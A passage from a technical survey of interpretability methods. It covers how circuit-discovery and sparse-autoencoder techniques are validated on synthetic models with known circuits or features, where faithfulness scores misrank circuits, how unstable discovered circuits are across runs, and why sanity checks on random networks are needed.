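Most of *MIB* uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. It therefore measures circuit faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and computes the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, exact edge patching scored best, at 0.02, where 0 is perfect, while plain EAP and both integrated versions scored 0.03. Exact edge patching thus found the circuits that best reproduced GPT-2's output, though it did worst at finding the known edges in the trained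 model. Across all tasks, EAP with integrated gradients did best on average. The comparison did not include ACDC.

*MIB*'s second track tests methods for finding where a network represents a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse-autoencoder features were no better than individual dimensions of the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark, in which combining several circuit methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well.

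Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network on some of the models, using the known circuits as labels. On 16 other models, its median AUROC was 0.946. A version that could not pass information between edges still reached 0.926, so most of the performance came from each edge's own features. Strict training may partly explain this, because it leaves components outside the circuit nearly inert and therefore easy to spot. When they tried to plant new circuits, only 8 of 30 additional programs produced a model that passed their check.

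Yin and colleagues tested their method, which runs a regression on recorded activations, on 16 synthetic models and the indirect object task. It matched EAP and EAP's integrated version in structural Hamming distance and took less time. But strict training leaves few outside influences for a regression to miss, so this result is weak evidence about how well the method works when there are hidden common causes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench to examine whether a score can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

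### Are the models realistic enough?

A method's results on these models may not carry over to networks whose circuits nobody designed. Lindner and colleagues accept this for Tracr, describing a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods may rely on properties that only trained models have. A failure on a compiled model is therefore not conclusive either.

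Gupta and colleagues reply that strict training removes much of the problem. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the strictly trained model's weight distribution had a divergence of 0.16 from that of an ordinarily trained model, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured the accuracy of the circuits it kept. Across five tasks, the results for ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with those for strictly trained models and at 0.57 with those for compiled models.

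The second comparison is better evidence, because a histogram of weights ignores how they are arranged. Models given interchange training without the strictness loss were slightly closer to ordinary models on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a claim. If the differences are real, strict training makes models somewhat less realistic but gives a more reliable answer key.

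Another of their measurements shows how far the models still are from GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small's published circuit for the indirect object task, swapping one component changed the output in only 2.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside the circuit. These figures exclude the first MLP, which the published circuit does not label and which changed the output almost every time it was swapped. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. In most of the 16 strictly trained models, by contrast, swapping any circuit component changed every output. A circuit is much easier to find when its components have so much more effect than the others.

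Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform one task each, but argue that if a method fails on them, it will not give faithful results on large models. The failure of plain EAP in 2024 is a reason to doubt this, because it may have come from flat losses that a different output measure would have avoided.

Some evidence supports using RASP programs as a model of what transformers learn. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a smaller program that was sufficient. They often recovered simple programs from models that worked on longer inputs than those in training. The tasks were limited to algorithms and formal languages, so the result does not extend to everyday text.

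### Which assumptions the models can break

Neither collection contains cycles, because each model computes its answer in one forward pass. Strict training also suppresses influence from outside the circuit, including most backups and hidden causes. These models are therefore good for testing whether a method finds a simple circuit when little else affects the output, but they mostly leave out the harder cases.

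Causal faithfulness is a partial exception, because the models' variables have no added noise. In the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the tokens fully determine `is_x`, so PC could delete the true link from `is_x` to the output, as it does with any noiseless copy.

Testing methods on hidden common causes would need no new training method. A tester could choose a program in which one variable feeds two others and leave the component for that variable out of the record. The strictness loss would help limit other outside influences.

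A backup has to be part of the program. The following design is a proposal that Gupta and colleagues did not build. Let X be 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and let A be the output of an attention head that copies X. An MLP in a later layer computes B = r × max(X − A, 0), and the model outputs A + B. In an ordinary run, A equals X and B is 0. If a researcher sets A to 0 where X is 1, B rises to r, so the model's output falls by 1 − r instead of by 1. Raising r from 0 to 1 turns a model with no backup into one with a perfect backup.

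The published losses would not be enough to train this model. B is zero on every ordinary input, so swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, and the backup could form in some other part of the network. The strictness loss would not detect this because it swaps outside parts only while A is intact. Training should therefore include runs in which X is 1 but both A and B take their values from an input where X is 0. The output must then be 0, and any other result means the backup is somewhere else.

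As a control, the same design can make B a counterweight to A. If B is −rA, setting A to 0 again lowers the output by 1 − r, even though the model has no backup.

Feedback would require repeated passes. Another proposal is to strictly train a transformer to compute one update of the earlier loop between Y and Z, with a weight of 0.5 from Y to Z and a return weight of b. Its output would become its next input, with the noise terms fixed, until Y and Z settled. Recording only the settled values would give the method a cyclic system, and raising b from 0 to 0.5 would increase the violation. If b were an input, the same weights could be used for every value of b. To intervene on Y, the researcher would have to hold Y fixed on every pass. The designer should check the settled values as well as the single update, because small errors can build up over repeated passes.

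## Scores that prefer the wrong circuit

When nobody knows a network's true circuit, researchers judge a proposed one by a score. They can test the score separately from any method of searching for circuits by using systems with a known structure. If a score ranks a wrong circuit above a better one, improving the search will not help.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, introduced a way to test detailed claims about what each part of a network computes. A hypothesis consists of a small graph of calculations and a mapping from each calculation to a part of the network. For example, the hypothesis might be that part A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, part B checks whether the second number is, and the output depends only on whether at least one check succeeds.

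If this is true, two kinds of swap should not worsen the network's performance. A tester can replace A's activation with its activation on any other input whose first number gives the same result on the check. The tester can also replace the activation of any part that is unimportant under the hypothesis with that part's activation on any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all the allowed swaps at once, choosing inputs at random. It then compares the network's average loss with the original loss. Researchers often report the share of loss recovered, which is 100 per cent if the loss is unchanged and 0 per cent if it is as high as with shuffled labels.

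Resampling replaces an activation with one from another input. The two common alternatives replace it with zero or with its average over many inputs. Redwood Research prefers resampling because the claim being tested is that an activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network could work without it. Zero or the average may be a value that the component never produces, and the network's response to such a value is weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

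In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, a hypothesis with three claims recovered 72 per cent of the loss. Leaving out one of its more detailed claims raised the figure to 84 or 88 per cent, because a vaguer hypothesis allows fewer swaps.

### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small synthetic arithmetic graphs by altering the correct hypothesis for each graph and checking whether the loss rises. In the first experiment, the graph adds four random digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses cover every possible order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss grew as the hypotheses got more of the additions wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as it should, because the graph adds them to each other.

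Scrubbing does not test how the network does the computation inside a single node of the hypothesis. If one node is labelled "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. A hypothesis that divides quicksort into its steps also specifies intermediate results, so scrubbing can reject it if the network uses mergesort.

A more serious failure involves a hypothesis that gets the inputs wrong. The graph receives three digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1. The label is the sum of all four, but the graph mistakenly adds 2, so it is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which lets the tester replace it at random:

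- In a quarter of cases 1 becomes −1, which cancels the graph's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In another quarter −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining half the number stays the same, and the error is 2.

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. But with squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, showing that the hypothesis is false.

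The other example is less convincing. The label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The graph returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The intact and scrubbed graphs are both wrong about half the time, which *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* counts as full recovery. But shuffled labels give the same loss, so the share of loss recovered is undefined (zero divided by zero).

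The tester can avoid both failures by comparing the scrubbed output with the original output on each input. In the example with the extra 2, half of the outputs change. One commenter on the post defends the average loss because part of a network's output may be random interference, which an explanation of the network's overall performance need not reproduce. But what looks like noise on one dataset may matter on another, as someone points out in a further reply.

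Redwood Research had already warned that the method may accept false or incomplete hypotheses, and gave two cases. In the first, a network contains a heuristic and a component that suppresses it. On inputs where the heuristic is right, the suppression only does harm, so scrubbing it away improves performance and can hide the loss from omitting something useful. In the second, errors are correlated. If two error terms each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their sum has variance 3. Resampling them separately reduces this to 2, so a hypothesis that ignores the correlation can look better than one that includes it. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add to the hypothesis whatever detail changes the result most.

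### Two circuits of the same size

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a score can still rank the worse of two circuits higher when it compares a circuit's output with the intact model's on each prompt, which rules out cancellation between prompts. They test this on ten InterpBench models, each with a planted circuit, and on four tasks with circuits published by earlier researchers. Three of these tasks use GPT-2 small: indirect object identification, forming acronyms, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than). The fourth, completing Python documentation, uses a four-layer model.

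Let M be the intact model, S a circuit and a the kind of replacement applied to everything outside S. The score to be tested is

F_a(S) = −average over validation prompts of KL(p_M ‖ p_(S,a)),

where p_M and p_(S,a) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to possible answers. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, so a higher F means a closer match. The standard for judging F is

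Q(S) = average over test prompts of the share of answers on which S, under resampling, agrees with M.

For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are late enough. The score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B).

Geng and colleagues made their own candidate circuits to keep search methods out of the comparison. They removed k components from the known or published circuit and added k from outside it, with k ranging from one to three quarters of the circuit. This gave up to 180 equal-sized candidates per task, or up to 16,110 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the score misranked.

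| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3 | 1.1–21.6 | 8.4–70.2 |

Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks, even with resampling. On Greater-Than with zero replacement, choosing the circuit with the higher score was slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was an average of 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

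Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method returned. On the four tasks in pretrained models, the score with resampling misranked 13.2 per cent of circuit pairs from edge subnetwork probing, 15.9 per cent from EAP, 20.6 per cent from ACDC and 24.4 per cent from EAP with integrated gradients. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did about as badly overall.

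Many of these reversals involve near-ties. Each task has 100 test prompts, each tested with three sources of replacement activations, so one changed answer moves Q by a third of a point on a task with one answer per prompt. Among the edited circuits in pretrained models, the median gap in misranked pairs under resampling was 1 point, or about three answers out of 300. Another set of prompts could easily reverse such a pair. The gap was at least 5 points in only 333 of the 2,879 reversals, and in 36 of the 959 among circuits from discovery methods. The high rate for EAP with integrated gradients partly reflects how similar its circuits were, since the wrong choice was only 1.1 points worse on average.

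Reversals are much more common with zero replacement, and their gaps are larger. But Q always uses resampling, so when F uses zeros, a reversal means that the two kinds of replacement rank the circuits differently. Redwood Research's argument is a reason to trust resampling more, but Q cannot be used to decide which ranking is right because it uses resampling itself.

### Comparisons with the planted circuit

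Held-out agreement tests a circuit's behaviour, and a circuit can pass without containing the right mechanism. In one InterpBench model, circuits missing three quarters of the reference edges still agreed with the model on 90 per cent of answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their result as a failure relative to behaviour.

Only the comparisons between an InterpBench model's planted circuit and an alternative involve a known answer. Even there, the planted circuit is a coarse version of the true graph. To run it in their edge-based test, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted component, which turned 30 listed edges into 587 in one model. The edited alternatives gave these results:

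| Replacement | Comparisons | Misranked | Misranked by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1,769 | 50 | 0 |
| Mean | 1,769 | 84 | 1 |
| Zero | 1,769 | 539 | 364 |

The last column is the study's strongest evidence that a score can rank a wrong mechanism above the right one. The planted circuits all agreed with their models on more than 97 per cent of answers, so no alternative could exceed a planted circuit's agreement by 5 points. Therefore, in all 364 cases, the altered circuit scored higher than the planted one but reproduced the model less well. This never happened with resampling. One possible reason is that strict training allows constants outside the circuit, which resampling preserves and zeroing removes.

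A misranking by a smaller margin can be one in which the score preferred the planted circuit, because Q decides which circuit counts as better. In three InterpBench models, the circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients had an average agreement of 100 per cent, while the planted circuits had 97.8, 98.8 and 99.4 per cent. With zero replacement, the score ranked the planted circuit higher in all 85 comparisons. The study counts all 85 as misrankings, although a researcher looking for the mechanism would call them correct.

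A more direct test would compare F with the known structure, without using Q, by checking whether F falls as the number of swaps k in the edited circuits rises. A circuit with k swaps lacks k reference edges and has k extra ones, so its structural Hamming distance from the reference is 2k. Many of the added edges may be inert, so the test should count only edges with a measurable effect.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

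Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes what they compute. One circuit may be less affected by the replacements than another without being a better account of the model.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods. In each pair, Q differed by at least 0.5 points and the reversal persisted on new prompts. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them. They then restored the intact model's signals in a random subset of these groups, left the other replacements in place and recalculated F. They tried ten subsets at each of five sizes, from 80 per cent of the groups down to 5 per cent. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset reversed the ranking on both the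 validation prompts and the test prompts. In 60 pairs, a subset of the smallest size was enough, typically a single receiving component with 17 connections.

This result shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, and because the two sets of prompts agree, it is unlikely to be a fluke of particular prompts. It is weaker evidence that restoring the signals corrects the ranking, because each pair had up to 50 chances to reverse and the study has no matched random controls. Restoring signals to correctly ranked pairs would show how often the same procedure makes a correct ranking wrong. If that happened almost as often, the 96 reversals would only mean that the rankings are easy to disturb.

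At least four of the 96 also moved the preference away from a planted circuit, because they came from comparisons where the alternative had the higher Q. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself.

### Circuits that change between runs

A score can only rank the circuits that a search returns, and these can vary considerably from run to run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP and related methods. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. For each dataset, they drew 100 bootstrap samples (prompts drawn with replacement) and reran the whole discovery process on each. They compared circuits by the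 Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. It ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement. Of the eight reported combinations, only the latter passed the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest.

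New datasets from the same kind of source gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. But a new dataset also brings sampling noise, so it should not produce more stable circuits than a bootstrap sample of the same size, and the conditions probably differed in other ways. On the indirect object task, for example, the base Llama's circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15 per cent with new datasets. Instability is less surprising in circuits that match the model so poorly. However, GPT-2 small's circuits for this task had 11 per cent disagreement, and their average index was still only 0.67.

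Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates of the same effects often exceeded their mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but what remains can change which edges pass a cutoff. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and each effect's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge gets the higher average more than a third of the time. If the cutoff falls between the two true effects, which edges enter the circuit depends on the prompts sampled.

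Settings also affect which circuit a method finds. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave a circuit of 28, with only three edges in common. A fixed setting can also hide instability. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple artificial proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense and a sparse model overlapped strongly when they broke ties between equally scored heads by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

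More data can reduce instability caused by sampling, but it cannot distinguish between redundant pathways that explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat instability as consistent with several valid circuits, but not as proof that they exist.

A synthetic test needs more than one run at each violation strength. Suppose breaking an assumption raises a method's structural Hamming distance by three edges on average, and the distance has a standard deviation of four edges between runs. Detecting the increase with 80 per cent probability then takes about 28 runs at each setting, each with new samples and a new random seed.

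When the graph is known, repeated runs also help identify the cause of an error. If a method finds a true edge in only half of its runs, it may just need more data. If it misses the edge every time, the cause is more likely to be a violated assumption or a flaw in the method. Consistent results can still be wrong, because a hidden common cause can produce the same false link in every run.

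## Synthetic activations with known features

A structure learner can make no mistakes of its own and still return a wrong graph, because it has to work with the variables it receives. In a language model, these are often the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may not match the features the model uses. A chain of three variables shows the problem:

Y = X + U

Z = Y + V

X, U and V are independent, with variance one. X affects Z only through Y, so PC finds X and Z independent given Y and deletes the link between them. If the record contains Y + E instead of Y, where E is measurement error with variance one, the partial correlation between X and Z given the recorded value is 0.32. About 80 samples are enough to detect this correlation, so PC then keeps a false link between X and Z.

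*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) gives the same example with exercise, burned calories and weight loss. It also distinguishes the noise U, which changes Y and therefore Z, from the error E, which changes only the recorded value of Y. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) connects this problem to hidden variables, since the real Y is unrecorded and the recorded value is only one of its effects.

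*Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points out that if the variance of the error is known, one can correct the covariances and run PC as usual. That correction assumes random error, but an autoencoder feature that responds to Y and also a little to X has an error that depends on another variable in the graph, so subtracting a variance won't fix it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a study of generative models, already runs PC on autoencoder features. It records which features are among the strongest for each sample and gives PC the resulting table of ones and zeros.

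### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

Checking the features themselves requires activations whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator for such activations. It produces them in superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, and what a reading of one feature picks up from the others is called interference.

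Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, which is a random vector of length one, and a firing probability pᵢ. For every sample, the generator first draws a Gaussian value for each feature:

gᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼεⱼ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

The εⱼ are a few random factors that all features share, Fᵢⱼ is the weight of factor j on feature i, and ηᵢ is the feature's own noise. The generator sets δᵢ so that gᵢ has variance one. A feature fires if its value passes a threshold, and then receives a strength:

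zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), and otherwise 0

cᵢ = zᵢ × max(0, μᵢ + σᵢeᵢ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so feature i fires with probability pᵢ. The strength has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ before the maximum removes negative values, and eᵢ is standard Gaussian noise.

Some features also form trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does. If several children of one parent would fire, the generator keeps one at random. It then multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean. The activation is the sum of all the directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector b:

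a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

### One sample, step by step

A toy version with four features in three dimensions shows each step. "Animal" fires on 30 per cent of samples and "outdoors" on 20 per cent. "Dog" and "bird" are children of "animal", and each should fire on 10 per cent.

Suppose a single shared factor has a weight of 0.5 on "animal" and "outdoors", and no weight on the other two features. In this sample the factor is 1.5, and the features' own noise is 0.2 for "animal" and 0.3 for "outdoors". Their Gaussian values are 0.92 and 1.01, above their thresholds of 0.52 and 0.84, so both fire. Without the shared factor, the values would have been 0.2 and 0.3, so neither feature would have fired.

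The generator turns a child feature off when its parent is inactive or a sibling is chosen instead, so it raises the child's initial probability of firing to compensate. For "dog" and "bird", this probability becomes 0.44 and the threshold becomes 0.14. Their values, 0.6 and 0.3, both exceed the threshold. Their parent, "animal", is active, so neither is blocked, but only one can stay active, and the generator randomly picks "dog".

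The strengths are 6 for "animal", whose mean is 5, 4 for "dog" and 5 for "outdoors". The generator multiplies the strength of "dog" by 6/5, which gives 4.8. With b at zero and the directions below, the activation is

6 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.8 × (0, 1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (9, 4.8, 4).

The direction for "bird" is (0, 0, 1). Projecting the activation onto it gives 4, even though "bird" is off, because the direction for "outdoors" overlaps with it. The projection for "animal" is 9 instead of 6 for the same reason.

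### The standard model and its two scores

The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. About 34 features fire in each sample, with typical strengths between 4 and 5. If their directions are effectively random, projecting a sample onto one feature's direction picks up interference from the others with a standard deviation of about 1.

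The 128 trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. In each tree, every parent has four children and the lowest features are three steps from the root. Twenty-five shared factors also add weak correlations. According to the published formulas, these factors account for about a quarter of the variance of each Gaussian value, and the correlation between two such values is typically about 0.05 or −0.05.

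Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents (learned features). This is deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

One ground-truth score measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. It pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total overlap, then averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The baseline is roughly 0.15, which a dictionary of random directions would score. Even with a perfect score of 1, the autoencoder would have found only a quarter of the features.

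The other score measures how well each latent detects when the true feature with the closest direction fires. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

### Why good reconstruction did not mean good recovery

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs, each at several levels of sparsity. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, best matched the known features in direction and firing despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the best explained variance but matched the features poorly on both measures.

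Even the Matryoshka design reached a firing score of only about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The classifiers had the advantage of labels showing when each feature fired, but their scores show that the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately.

The trees are one reason reconstruction can mislead. In the toy example, "animal" is always active when "dog" is, and their strengths rise and fall together. An autoencoder can use one latent for the combination and another for animals that are not dogs. It then reconstructs a dog almost as well with one active latent as with two, but its "animal" latent misses every dog. This is called feature absorption. A shortage of latents adds to the problem, because a latent that blends several features can reduce the error more than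 one that represents a single feature exactly.

Another weakness of matching pursuit is that it can use accidental overlaps between directions, because it chooses latents one at a time, each time taking whichever best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its direction and firing scores fell. For the other designs, explained variance fell along with these scores.

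The gap can appear without trees or a shortage of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active features. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which allows exactly 20 active latents in each sample instead of 20 on average, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was solvable and the difference came from the training method.

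With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

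### Which proxy scores track true quality

On a real language model, researchers can't compute the ground-truth scores, so they use proxies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the proxies in SAEBench, a widely used test suite. The generator could check three of them:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier that may use only k latents and measures how well it detects a concept.
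- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) turns off the N latents that matter most for detecting one concept, and checks whether detection of that concept suffers more than detection of related ones.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together. It then turns off the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

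Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench-16k and built a synthetic version of each proxy. The table shows rank correlations between the proxies and the ground-truth scores. The tasks use the 4,096 most frequent features, which Chanin assumes are roughly the ones the autoencoders learn. The combined tasks also include rarer features.

| Proxy | Latents used or turned off | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with firing score |
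|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked the quality of the directions reasonably well, but it can't distinguish good autoencoders from better ones when the task is to detect single features with 16 latents. Almost every autoencoder did this with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP was unrelated to the direction score. It tracked that score better on rare features that the autoencoders were not expected to represent.

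At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 exact directions and exact firing, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though it otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse, possibly because a good autoencoder keeps the unwanted attribute in very few latents, so turning off 500 mostly removes other information. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents both fell as training progressed. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

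Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with the direction score was 0.90 in one variant of the generator and −0.10 in another. This result is weaker because each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The generator could not test the remaining proxies because they need text to describe or a model to intervene on. A more serious limit for causal work is that sparse probing uses only the latents' firing and ignores their directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, its sparse-probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, even though editing the model along the shuffled directions would have changed the wrong things. Its score on RAVEL, a proxy that measures such edits, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

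### What this implies for causal graphs

These studies measure features, not causal graphs. The consequences below are inferences from the generator's equations, and nobody has tested them by running a structure learner on the data it generates.

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least 12,288 true features have no latent of their own. They still contribute to the activation and affect any latent that overlaps with them, so each can act as a hidden common cause of several latents. If the autoencoder represents exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, the missing ones are all childless or outside the trees. They don't cause any other true feature, so they distort the graph only through their effect on overlapping latents. An autoencoder that misses a parent such as "animal" distorts the graph more, because it also hides a common cause of the true features "dog" and "bird".

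The 25 shared factors would remain even with a perfect dictionary. They make features with no causal arrow between them fire together, so a structure learner that draws one is wrong. The correlations are weak. For two features that each fire on 1 per cent of samples, a Gaussian correlation of 0.05 becomes a correlation of about 0.004 between their firings. Detecting that takes roughly 470,000 samples, far fewer than the 200 million on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each autoencoder.

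The trees are the exception, because a parent does affect its children. The 4,096 most frequent features are connected by 3,968 arrows from parent to child. PC could find these links but could not determine their direction from the tree structure alone, because no feature has two parents. It would also link siblings, because they never fire together. These links would be false, since the generator selects between siblings before it sets their final strengths, so changing the final strength of "dog" has no effect on "bird". The same features include 5,952 sibling pairs, so even with perfect features and unlimited data, PC would draw more false sibling links than true parent-child links.

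Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. In the toy example, the firings of "animal" and "dog" have a correlation of 0.51. If the autoencoder learns one latent for dogs and another for other animals, the two latents never fire together and their correlation is −0.17. A structure learner could describe these latents correctly and still give a false account of the features. The same could happen in Causal Concept Graphs, which also uses autoencoder features.

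The weight of the shared factors could control the strength of hidden common causes, with zero meaning there are none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied a setting for this weight from 0 to 0.25 and found that stronger correlations slightly lowered firing scores. By their formulas, however, the generator shrinks all the weights once any feature's shared variance gets too close to one. With 25 factors, this happens at a setting of about 0.125, and raising the setting further has no effect. The typical correlation never exceeds about 0.08, so a test of strong confounding would need weights chosen by hand.

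The generator also produces activations but has no later layers that use them, so the benchmark cannot test activation patching, circuit discovery or alignment search. Even perfect direction and firing scores would not show what happens when a researcher removes a feature from a real model. Guo and colleagues argue that claims about such effects need evidence about the specific intervention.

A tester can still intervene inside the generator by setting "animal" to zero and recomputing the sample with the same random draws. "Dog" then disappears because it depends on "animal", while "outdoors" stays because it is related to "animal" only through a shared factor. Testing a method that edits activations would require adding a layer that computes a known output from the activation.

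## Networks that lack the mechanism being sought

In most of the tests so far, researchers plant a structure and check whether a method finds it. In a negative test, they apply the method to a network that they know lacks the mechanism, so any mechanism it finds is a false positive. The easiest such network to make is an untrained one. Its weights are random, so it cannot have learned to judge sentiment or work out who received a drink.

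### Correlations and probes on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

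The paper's own example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the network, averages each layer's activations over the tokens, and finds the principal components of those averages (the directions in which they vary most). Some components correlate with whether the review is positive (p < 0.05).

At that threshold, 120 tests would produce about six false positives even if nothing were related. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 300 sentences and 120 tests, it raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.11 to about 0.20. The paper deliberately omits the correction. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not remain significant with it.

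Correction does not address the paper's other result, that a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted sentiment better than chance. This result may reflect more than luck, because a random network still gives different words different activations, and a probe can use them to learn which words are common in positive reviews. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computes sentiment.

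The remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies of it instead of with guessing. The p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies).

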